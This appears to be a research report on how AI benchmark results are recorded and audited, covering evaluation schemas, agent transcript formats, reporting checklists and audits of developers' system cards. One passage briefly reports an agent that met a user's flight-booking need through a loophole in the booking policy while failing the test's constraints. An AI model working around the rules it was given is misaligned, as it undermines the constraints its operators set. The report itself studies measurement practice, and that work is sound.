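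Record identifiers also drew criticism. The recommended identifier combines the test, the model and the record's creation time. Two runs at different temperatures therefore have identifiers that differ only in the time, and duplicate submissions of the same result get different identifiers.

Reviewers also disagreed about what to write when information is missing. The harness is a required field, but many testers use their own code, and contributors have filled the field in inconsistently. One proposal is to write "unknown" for both the name and the version, which would satisfy the requirement without telling readers anything. The reviewers had not decided whether numeric fields should follow the same rule. Without a single rule, missing information is easy to miscount. About 185,000 results omit the hosting platform and another 42,000 list it as "unknown", so a program that checks only for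 blank fields would count the second group as documented.

### Evaluation Cards and stable names

Batzner and colleagues' list of the most frequently tested models includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. If merged, the two entries would have 1,214 results and rank second, just ahead of GPT-4, instead of seventh and eighth. The list of sources also has separate entries for "Allen Institute for AI" and its short name, "Ai2".

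*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer on top of the database to give each model a stable name. For example, it treats "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as possible names for one model. The layer also adds release dates and other facts about models, and benchmark descriptions that a language model compiles from papers and online catalogs.

However, merging model names can hide differences between versions. The name "gpt-4-0613" refers to a fixed version from June 2023, while "gpt-4" has referred to different versions over time. A researcher studying how a model changed would need the original name as well as the stable one.

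Evaluation Cards also places each score on a path with up to five levels. Ghosh and colleagues use a reported score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH":

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | related tests | MATH |
| Composite | a collection that includes the test | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | one test with its own dataset and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | part of the test | advanced math |
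| Metric | the scoring rule | accuracy |

The path shows that the score covers one part of MATH-500, which a reader could not tell from the label "MATH". It serves much the same purpose as CMIP7's branded names. If a benchmark belongs to no collection, its path omits the second level.

The path doesn't include the harness, temperature or scaffold, so two scores with the same path can come from different setups. Evaluation Cards displays a separate warning when setups or scores differ. Keeping these settings out of the path is reasonable, because a path that included every setting would be very long and would change whenever someone corrected one.

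Good paths also depend on careful naming. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer* lists 93 benchmark families, including one with seven benchmarks called "How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation". That name looks like the title of a paper rather than a name for a group of related tests. CF discusses each new name, which is slow but would probably catch an entry like this.

### OpenEval and agent transcripts

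OpenEval organizes its data around test items instead of runs. Each entry contains one question and the responses of all the models that answered it. Every response has its own settings, prompt and scores. The collection has more than 225,000 items and 8 million responses from 64 benchmarks, or about 36 responses per item.

To find out which math problems every model gets wrong, a researcher only has to look at each OpenEval entry separately. With Every Eval Ever, the researcher has to find the same problem in many companion files, and many runs have no such file. But OpenEval can't use a paper that reports only an overall score. A program can convert data from one format to the other if the individual answers exist.

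Agents need a different kind of record, because a single answer may follow hundreds of actions. *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, from Harbor, a framework for running and testing agents, describes a common format for agent transcripts. Each numbered step has a source, a message and, where available, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the results. Prompt, output and cached tokens have separate fields, which could have prevented the uncertainty over token counts in the comparison of Goose and OpenCode.

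A checking program confirms that the steps are in order and that each tool result refers to an existing tool call, but it can't check whether a transcript includes everything that affected the agent. In an ATIF file from the Go programming language project, the model's temperature setting is in a free-form field called "extra", so software that reads only the standard fields would not find it.

Harbor can also load one agent's transcript into another agent. According to Harbor, this conversion may drop system messages, images and agent-specific details, and it does not restore the files in the sandbox. The second agent could therefore see a message confirming that the first had created a file, then find the file missing. A transcript is useful for studying a run, but it is not enough to restart the run from the same point.

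### Who uses the formats

Several independent tools support ATIF. Harbor produces ATIF transcripts for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and other agents, and Docent, Transluce's program for studying agent behavior, can import them. A Go package reads the format, and NVIDIA's *nat.atif* describes a version with some relaxed rules. The tools also differ in which version they use. Harbor's guide lists 1.4 as the current version, the Go package uses 1.7, and *atif*, an independent Python package, implements 1.8.

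Letta (2026) introduced a rival format to ATIF for agents that learn from past sessions. It leaves out much of the metadata to save tokens, and Letta considers ATIF better suited to replaying runs and benchmarking. A tester who kept only the shorter version might lose the token counts needed to compare costs.

Outside the coalition, the web publishing project Drupal has chosen the Every Eval Ever schema for its AI tools. Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking* explains that its developers first planned to add their own top-level section. The schema forbids this, so they put their information in the "additional_details" fields. Other programs can still read the standard part of the record, but interpreting the additions requires Drupal's documentation.

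Hugging Face has a simpler format for scores on its model pages, which requires only the dataset, the task and the score. The coalition's converter turns full records into this format and adds a link back to the original. It covers four tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K. Before submitting a score, it checks for existing ones and warns the contributor about conflicts. The model page still leaves out most of the settings, so readers need to follow the link to compare scores properly.

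There is little sign that frontier developers submit results directly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears among the 27 source organizations that Batzner and colleagues list. Google DeepMind accounts for 108 results, about 0.05% of the total. The company may not have submitted even these, because the source is the organization that provided a result, and volunteers can copy published scores into the database. Evaluation Cards classifies 8% of its scores as coming from a model's own developer, but that label means the developer ran the test, not necessarily that it uploaded the result.

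EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* asks developers to submit results with the temperature, token limit and harness, and, for agents, the plan and limits. A newer version of the request adds the reasoning budget and how the scaffold handles long histories. Organizations that submit through their own Hugging Face accounts get a mark showing that the data came from them. The mark is a weak incentive for a company that can already announce a score to a large audience on its own website and choose which settings to mention there.

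## Reporting checklists and audits of published AI results

If a developer publishes a score without the sampling temperature, the scaffold or the number of attempts, no schema can recover them. Several groups have therefore written checklists of what a report should contain. Others have checked how much of this information published results include.

### What four checklists ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Most criteria have a minimum level and a level for full credit. To meet the minimum for elicitation, a report must explain how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and whether it had tools or a scaffold. Full credit also requires the temperature, the limits on tokens or time, and much more detail about the prompts.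 A separate criterion requires a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs.

A report can therefore meet the minimum for elicitation without giving a temperature, even though this setting alone changed one coding agent's score by 11 points. McCaslin and colleagues' sample text for the criterion also omits the temperature. It gives limits of 16,384 tokens and 120 seconds per answer and states that the testers kept the best of five answers, but a strict grader would have to withhold full credit because of the omission.

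Some details, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards, could help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer leave these out if it shares them with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on who tested a model and under what conditions. Its checklist covers which scaffolding and tools the testers used, how much time and computing power they had, and who paid them. It omits temperature and the number of attempts, and refers readers to other guides for the test procedure.

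*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes 27 questions about a benchmark, not about a particular run. The protocol description is supposed to include the temperature, top-p (another sampling setting) and the maximum answer length. But the example factsheet for HumanEval, a programming test, only explains that the model writes a function and software tests it. It gives no temperature or number of attempts, although it includes a warning that prompt formatting changes performance by 10%. Even a complete factsheet could only recommend a temperature, because it can't show which one a later tester used.

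Evaluation Cards, the layer that gives models and benchmarks stable names, also has a reporting framework. To develop it, Reuel and colleagues searched for papers on AI evaluation practice and narrowed 748 candidates to 52. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations, which the team sorted into five stages, from designing a test to publishing the results. The team kept only items likely to appear in published material, because evaluators have rarely filled in long forms by hand. This left 28 fields and excluded, for example, decisions testers make before a run.

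| Checklist | What it documents | Elicitation and scaffold | Sampling | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | a test in a developer's report | prompts, tools, scaffold; token or time limits for full credit | sampling method; temperature and number of runs for full credit | written template |
| Audit Cards | an audit of a model | scaffold, tools, time, computing power | no specific question | checklist |
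| Eval Factsheets | a benchmark | prompt format | temperature, top-p, maximum length | template or web form |
| Evaluation Cards | published results | plan and limits, for agents | temperature, token limit | database record |

Only Evaluation Cards is built on machine-readable records, and it accepts incomplete ones. A developer could satisfy STREAM with a few paragraphs in a PDF, and someone would then have to copy the settings into a database.

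### Official guidance

The US standards agency, NIST, announced a draft guide to automated tests of language models, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the guide's practices as voluntary, so the draft does not oblige anyone to publish their test settings, in machine-readable form or otherwise.

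In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes issued a best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) that excludes evaluations of agents because they raise additional questions about scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other guides for the rest. It therefore gives the least help with agent evaluations, which depend most on the scaffold.

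Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 governance frameworks, including laws, international statements and company policies. They gave each framework one point for every category of information it explicitly called for evaluators to report. The EU AI Act, counted together with the third draft of its supplementary code of practice for general-purpose AI, was the only regulation to earn all nine points. Thirteen frameworks covered how the evaluation was done, but only two covered the access and resources that the testers had.

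A framework earns a point for mentioning a subject, however little detail it requires. A rule requiring a general description of the method would earn the same point as one requiring the exact temperature. The score applies only to a draft of the code, because the European Commission published the final version in July 2025, after this review. The review did not score file formats, but Staufer and colleagues suggested that future guidance should be more specific and include templates, which implies that the draft did not prescribe a detailed form for the results.

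### Audits of developers' system cards

Developers often publish a system card that describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, including system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.15 for describing how the testers carried out the evaluation and 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources. Only some reports described the scaffold in detail. Scores could also vary widely within a single company, and four Google DeepMind documents had averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

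In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three analysts scored the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

Counting criteria met at least in part, the o3 report's best result on any test was 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report's was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. If the developers had adopted each other's best practices, they could have met 16 of 23. None of the three reports met the other seven, which include the criterion on elicitation. The reports gave some basic information about prompts and tools, but apparently not enough to meet even STREAM's minimum.

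A virology test in the o3 report shows why such details matter. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but not that this version might be too easy to separate the two models. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so OpenAI could not have compared the two versions in its report.

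Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details because those details could help attackers or have commercial value. The concern about attackers is plausible for a prompt that defeats a safeguard, but much less so for a temperature setting or the number of runs.

This audit covers only three reports from spring 2025, all published before STREAM existed. The auditors chose companies that already disclosed a lot, so typical reports were probably worse. They also helped write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing that it was useful. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time, so the results may not apply to system cards from late 2026.

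### The Evaluation Cards audit

A much larger audit relies on software instead of human readers. Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to 101,955 public results for 5,816 models. Their main findings use different units:

| Unit | Number | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model, benchmark and metric | 50,461 | 96.5% lack at least one minimal reproducibility field |
| Benchmark | 635 | median documentation completeness is 10.7% |
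| Model and benchmark | 49,865 | 98.2% have results from only one party |
| Same metric reported by several organizations | 181 | 51.9% diverge by more than the 5% threshold |

For an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark, the reproducibility test requires only the temperature and the token limit, but the temperature is missing in 93.9% of cases and the token limit in 95.6%. For agents, the record must also include the limits on the run and an evaluation plan describing the steps of the scaffold, and both are missing in every case. Even the 3.5% that pass may be impossible to reproduce, because the test does not check for the prompt, the random seed or the hardware.

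The median completeness score of 10.7% is weak evidence that benchmark creators documented their work badly. It corresponds to three of the 28 fields, and many of the other fields come from AI-written benchmark descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The median therefore falls among the two-thirds of benchmarks without a description, some of which may have excellent papers that the software has not yet processed.

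When only one party has reported a model's score on a benchmark, readers can't check it against anyone else's. This matters most when that party is the model's developer. Developers are the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

Organizations that report the same metric often disagree. For example, the three that tested GPT-5 on MATH-500 got scores from 84.7% to 98.9%. Scores diverged beyond the threshold in 94 of the 181 groups, or 51.9%. Reuel and colleagues also found a divergence in 7.2% of the about 900 model and benchmark pairs reported by more than one party. This figure is probably lower because the reports for most of these pairs have no metric in common, so the pairs count as having no divergence. The 51.9% figure is more useful to someone who already has two comparable scores, but neither figure is an error rate for published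 results in general.

Some of the disagreements may come from chance or from errors in matching names, rather than from differences in the test setup. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, and repeated runs of the same coding agent with identical settings have differed by up to 6 points. The software also has to match names that refer to the same thing. In samples of 200 names of each kind, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If it merges two different tests, their scores will look like a disagreement about one test.

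One large gap between scores may be an error of this kind. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the audit lists 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from the research organization Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from one billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two scores may belong to different models.

### Developers' reports compared with third-party reports

Developers and outside testers tend to report on different benchmarks, so comparing all of their records would be misleading. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 cases in which both had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outside testers' records had 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields filled in, and the developers' records had 0.0%.

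The observed average for third-party records is about what it would be if one record in six gave both the temperature and the token limit and the rest gave neither. Third-party testers did better than developers but still omitted most of the settings.

Pairing the results rules out the choice of models and benchmarks as an explanation for the gap, but the records may have reached the database in different ways. A converter can automatically copy the temperature from a harness log that a tester submits, while a volunteer copying a developer's score from an announcement could easily miss a temperature given in a footnote or appendix. The comparison is good evidence that users of the database can't find developers' settings there, but weaker evidence that developers never published them.

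### How 27% and 98% can both be true

Evaluation Cards takes its results from the Every Eval Ever database, whose maintainers counted missing fields differently. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each of the 31 reporting formats fills in a field, then averaged the 31 percentages. On average, 100% of a format's records include the model's name and 96% include the source of the benchmark. The averages are much lower for the settings, at 27% for the platform that served the model and 23% each for the temperature and the token limit. When all records are counted together, however, the platform is missing or "unknown" in more than 98% of them.

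The two platform figures differ because an average over formats gives a small leaderboard as much weight as a source with 160,000 results. Suppose eight of the 31 formats always name the platform and the other 23 never do. The average over formats is then 8/31, or 26%. If those eight formats together contain only 2% of the records, 98% of the records have no platform.

The 27% is the share of formats that include this information. The 98% is a share of all records, so it is the better guide for analyzing the whole database. The 23% for temperature is also a share of formats, not of records.

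The 98% mostly reflects a few large sources. alphaXiv provides 71% of the results and Hugging Face 12%, so a change in how these two record the platform could greatly change the overall figure even if testers changed nothing. The papers behind the alphaXiv records may report the scores in a table and the settings elsewhere. Some of the blanks may also be correct, because a model that runs on the tester's own computers has no hosting platform.

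Batzner and colleagues also acknowledge that the data available to them skew the database's coverage. Both audits omit results that nobody has contributed, and because the audits share a source, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

A setting missing from the public record may still exist in private files. For example, a tester who publishes only a score may still have the temperature in an Inspect log, and could easily fill the gap by releasing the log or a converted record. If the tester never saved the setting or has deleted the log, someone would have to run the evaluation again, and the original version of the model may no longer be available. Both audits covered only public records, so they can't show how many of the gaps are of each kind.

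## What a complete record of an AI evaluation run would contain

Before AI testers can fill the gaps that the audits found, they have to agree on which facts to keep, what to call them and who checks them. Most of the climate conventions have a usable counterpart:

| Climate convention | AI counterpart | Question it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard names | definitions of benchmarks and metrics | Do two "MATH" scores come from the same questions? |
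| Cell methods | the rule for combining attempts | Is 60% an average or the best of several tries? |
| Controlled vocabularies | registered model and scaffold versions | Which "gpt-4o" was it? |
| CMOR | software that writes and checks the record | Is anything missing or contradictory? |
| Data request | an agreed list of runs | Has anyone tested both models under the same settings? |

### From climate conventions to AI records

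CF's developers discuss every standard name individually, which would be impractical for the thousands of benchmarks in the Every Eval Ever database. It may also be unnecessary, because the 25 most common benchmark labels account for about a quarter of all results in the figures from Batzner and colleagues. A small committee could write careful definitions for those 25, covering the exact questions, the scoring rule and what counts as a success. Software could assemble the remaining names from parts, though a few of them might not describe anything real.

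Cell methods carry over especially well. Each method applies only to the axis listed with it, so in an example from the CF Conventions, a rainfall maximum over the area of a grid cell is not also a maximum over time. When there are several steps, CF lists them in the order they are applied. An example in the draft of the next version, for monthly maxima of daily rainfall, lists the sum over each day before the maximum over the month.

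AI scores have at least two axes, attempts and tasks, and the order in which they are combined matters here too. Suppose an agent runs a two-task test twice, solving only task A in the first run and only task B in the second. Taking the better attempt at each task and then averaging over the tasks gives 100%. Averaging over the tasks in each run and then taking the better run gives 50%. A tester could call either figure "best of two", but in CF's notation the first would be "attempts: maximum tasks: mean" and the second "tasks: mean attempts: maximum".

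A controlled vocabulary would list dated model versions and numbered scaffold releases, so that a checker could reject "gpt-4o" without a date. Scaffolds change too often for people to register each release by hand, but software could identify each version by a fingerprint of its code, which would change with any edit. One commenter in the EvalEval Coalition's schema review proposes a mandatory field for whether the model ran locally or through an API, with a link to the weights unless they are closed. That field would not help when a host changes a model without changing its name.

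CMOR's example suggests that software should write the record. The harness can copy the settings it used without typing errors and prevent a record from being completed while a required field is empty. A checker could then test whether the scored and excluded tasks add up to the size of the benchmark, and whether the overall score follows from the individual results. Batzner and colleagues' checker already looks at field types, permitted values and missing files, so recalculating the score would be a natural next step. However, a checker can't confirm from the record alone that the recorded settings, such as temperature, were the ones actually used.

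The counterpart of the data request would be a list of runs that testers carry out for every major model, with a reason for each run. A core list might have ten benchmarks of 100 tasks, one common scaffold, three token limits and five attempts per task at each limit, for a total of 15,000 attempts per model. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of about $1.84 per attempt. At that price, the core list would cost roughly $28,000 per model, although newer models and longer tasks could cost far more. Safety researchers could add runs with stronger elicitation, and businesses could add runs with cheaper settings.

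### An invented record

The record below is invented, including the model, scaffold, benchmark and numbers. It is part of a comparison between models. "Equal" marks a field that testers should hold equal across the models. "Record" marks one they only need to record. "Tester" marks one they may choose separately for each model, as long as they report the choice.

| Field | Invented value | Treatment |
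|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | RepairTest 2.1, all 200 tasks | Equal |
| Metric | share of attempts in which the repaired program passes every test | Equal |
| Model version | example-3-2026-10-01 | Record |
| Access route | developer's API; numerical precision not disclosed | Record |
| Dates of the run | November 3 to 5, 2026 | Record |
| Scaffold | OpenLoop 1.4.2, with a fingerprint of its code | Equal |
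| Prompt and history | instructions attached; older messages summarized after 150,000 tokens | Equal |
| Tools | command line and file editor, no internet | Equal |
| Machine | 16 GB of memory guaranteed, 32 GB maximum | Equal |
| Token limit | 2 million per attempt, counting input (cached or not) and output | Equal |
| Time limit | 60 minutes per attempt | Equal |
| Tokens and time used | on average 740,000 tokens and 17 minutes | Record |
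| Reasoning effort | "high"; on average 21,000 reasoning tokens | Tester |
| Temperature | 1.0, as the developer recommends | Tester |
| Attempts | 5 per task | Equal |
| Rule for combining them | attempts: mean tasks: mean | Equal |
| Grader | the benchmark's software tests, version 2.1; no AI judge | Equal |
| Rule for exclusions | rerun an attempt if the environment fails to start; exclude the task after three failures | Equal |
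| Excluded items | 4 tasks; 11 attempts at other tasks rerun | Record |
| Score | 60.0% (588 of 980 attempts) | Record |
| Uncertainty | standard error 3.0 points; standard deviation between runs 2.0 points | Record |
| Item file | 980 results, with a checksum | Record |

The item file lets readers rescore the same attempts under a different rule. Suppose the agent solved 147 of the 196 remaining tasks at least once in five attempts and 88 of them all five times. Its score would be 75.0% if one success were enough and 44.9% if all five attempts had to succeed. Counting the four excluded tasks as failures would lower the average from 60.0% to 58.8%.

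Exclusions need a rule because a tester who reruns only disappointing attempts can raise a score without improving the agent. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a comparison of agents on puzzle games, sets out its rules for excluding and replacing whole runs. Each combination of agent, model and reasoning effort was run to completion three times. The paper reports that exclusions left five combinations with only two runs, so readers can see which averages are based on less data.

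Reasoning effort is hard to hold equal across models because each developer defines its own levels. OpenAI does not publish the token budgets behind its settings, as Kapoor and colleagues note, so "high" for one model may allow far more reasoning than "high" for another. The invented record therefore gives the number of reasoning tokens as well as the effort label. Temperature is left to the tester because a value that suits one model can handicap another.

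Equal token limits also do not guarantee equal budgets. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of research on agents' tools, argues that an exact equal-budget claim needs a common cap set in advance and rules for how each system may use it. One scaffold might use two million tokens on a single long attempt, while another writes four short drafts and submits the best. Both stay within the limit, but the second gets four chances. A tester who wants to compare models at equal budgets would also have to fix the number of drafts.

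The record for an agent that acts on other people's behalf needs more than one success field. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends separate counts of tasks attempted, completed technically, completed within the rules, and completed with outside verification, along with a note of whether the run affected other people or live systems. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5, which was supposed to book a flight, solved the user's problem through a loophole in the policy but failed the test. A single pass-or-fail field could not record both that the customer got what they wanted and that the agent did not meet the test's constraints.

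### How strict should the standard be?

Accepting partial records keeps results that a strict rule would exclude. If the database that Reuel and colleagues audited had required even the minimal settings, it would have shrunk to fewer than 1,800 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Reuel and colleagues describe Evaluation Cards as a permissive standard and argue that a partly completed record is still structured enough to compare with others. But a permissive database gives testers little reason to document their runs fully. If a score without a temperature attracts as much attention as a fully documented one, the extra work brings no reward. This matters more for recent runs than for old papers, whose settings may be lost.

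A required minimum list would remove that choice for new runs. This can work, since CMIP centers do supply the required attributes when the archive rejects files without them. The list could be short, because only fields whose absence blocks people's work need to be compulsory. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, who distinguished these fields from ones that were merely useful.

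CMIP controls an archive that modeling centers want to be in, while an AI company can publish a score on its own website. Leaderboards, conferences or government buyers would have to enforce a reporting standard for AI evaluations. To stop testers from writing "unknown" in every field, a checker could reject that answer for any setting the tester controlled.

Others want to standardize the run itself through a common harness. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tests 14 models in one scaffold, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules. It avoids products such as Claude Code because they change between releases, which makes earlier scores impossible to reproduce. As evidence that its scaffold does not favor Claude, it reports that three models from other developers had fewer rejected tool calls than Claude Sonnet 4.6. This makes one kind of bias less likely, but a model can make valid tool calls and still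 perform far below its best. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* warns that a restrictive harness can limit a model's performance, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. An error in a common harness can also affect every score, much as an error in a CMOR table affects every modeling center.

The remaining option is to let each developer use its best setup and disclose it. Developers know their models well, and the score would reflect what customers use. But when a developer tries many setups, the highest score is likely to be inflated by chance. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good setups, runs each once and publishes the highest score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the published score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. The record would therefore need to include the number of setups tried, and the developer should choose among them using separate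 tasks. The disclosure also has to be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the run, and a company may refuse to share that much if its scaffold is a product.

The minimum list is the best-supported option for new runs, because both a common harness and a developer's best setup need it anyway. It takes little work if the harness fills it in. For existing results, partial records are usually the only option.

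### A score has no definition apart from its test

Near-surface air temperature means the same thing in every climate model and can be measured with a thermometer, but no such instrument exists for reasoning ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because a benchmark measures an abstract quality only indirectly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 78.2% define what they are meant to measure, but that 47.8% address something with no agreed definition.

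Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks for the same ability rank models in the same way. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings for each pair of benchmarks. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they also estimated how strongly sharing a subject or a score format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by an AI judge, predicted similar rankings. Sharing a format was about twice as strong a predictor as sharing a subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between AI judges and all other formats, sharing a subject no longer predicted similar rankings. The researchers assigned the subjects themselves and did not adjust for models' general ability, so the exact coefficients are somewhat uncertain.

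One example of a misleading label is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Even a complete record of a BBQ run would therefore not justify calling the score a measure of bias.

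Climate modelers have a milder version of this problem. Koster, Guo and colleagues (2009), in *On the Nature of Soil Moisture in Land Surface Models*, describe simulated soil moisture as highly model-dependent and warn against transferring one model's values directly into another. Dirmeyer, in *Soil Moisture Data Sets*, advises researchers to compare changes over time or spatial patterns instead of absolute values. Models do not always follow even the shared definitions. *Diagnosing the representation of surface and layered soil moisture* (2026) compared two CMIP6 variables that should agree for the top ten centimeters of soil. The variables agreed everywhere in some of the nine models, only in certain regions in others, and nowhere in a few. The causes included metadata errors and inconsistent definitions.

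Dirmeyer's advice applies only partly to AI. Comparing two models on the same test makes the scale's arbitrariness matter less, but their ranking still depends on the score format. A record should therefore name the test and its score format, and leave claims about "reasoning" or "bias" to the people who interpret the record.

### Items and transcripts that testers can't publish

Checking such claims requires the individual questions and answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the position paper behind OpenEval, gives an example from bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests in which one task asks which animal another animal fears. When the researchers grouped 1,000 items by how models performed on them, the groups largely matched the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "mouse". The scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends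 to name, which an overall percentage could not show.

But a published question can enter the training data of the next model, which may then reproduce the memorized answer. Publishing one climate model's temperatures does not make the next model's less informative in this way. The position paper responds that developers can more easily filter test items out of training data if the items are public. It also accepts three safeguards: withholding some items, giving access only to verified researchers, and releasing items after a fixed delay.

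Withheld items can also reveal contamination. If a model scores 85% on public questions and 70% on equally difficult private ones, it was probably trained on some of the public ones. However, testing a hosted model means sending the private questions to the host, so the tester has to trust the host not to keep them for training. If the questions are released after a delay, the tested model may no longer be available when outsiders can examine them.

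Hashes let testers verify test items without publishing the text. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and nobody can recover the text from it. Two testers can compare hashes to confirm that they used the same items, as Batzner and colleagues did in the HELM reruns. The Every Eval Ever schema also lets testers record a checksum of the whole item file. A developer could publish the checksum today and show the file to an auditor next year, and the auditor could confirm that nobody had changed it.

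Changing a single space changes a hash, so the same question formatted differently will not match. Someone can also confirm a guess at a short question by computing its hash. Adding a secret string before hashing prevents this, but then only people who know the string can compare items. A hash also can't show whether the grader marked an answer correctly.

Some material is unsuitable for publication at any time. A transcript may contain passwords, personal data, or instructions for an attack. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* asks testers to archive transcripts "subject to privacy and security constraints", which leaves open who decides and who may look. STREAM's rule for hazardous prompts, that an independent third party sees what the public can't, could apply more widely. One possible division would be:

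| Material | Public record | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, limits and counts | everything | nothing |
| Test items | hashes and a few examples | full text |
| Transcripts | tools used, token counts, type of failure | full text with passwords and personal data removed |
| Prompts that defeat safeguards | general description | exact wording |
| Secret scaffold | version and code fingerprint | code, or a supervised rerun |

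A fingerprint of the scaffold's code would be useful even if the code were secret. If a developer announced a ten-point improvement and the fingerprint had changed, readers would know that the improvement might not come entirely from the model.
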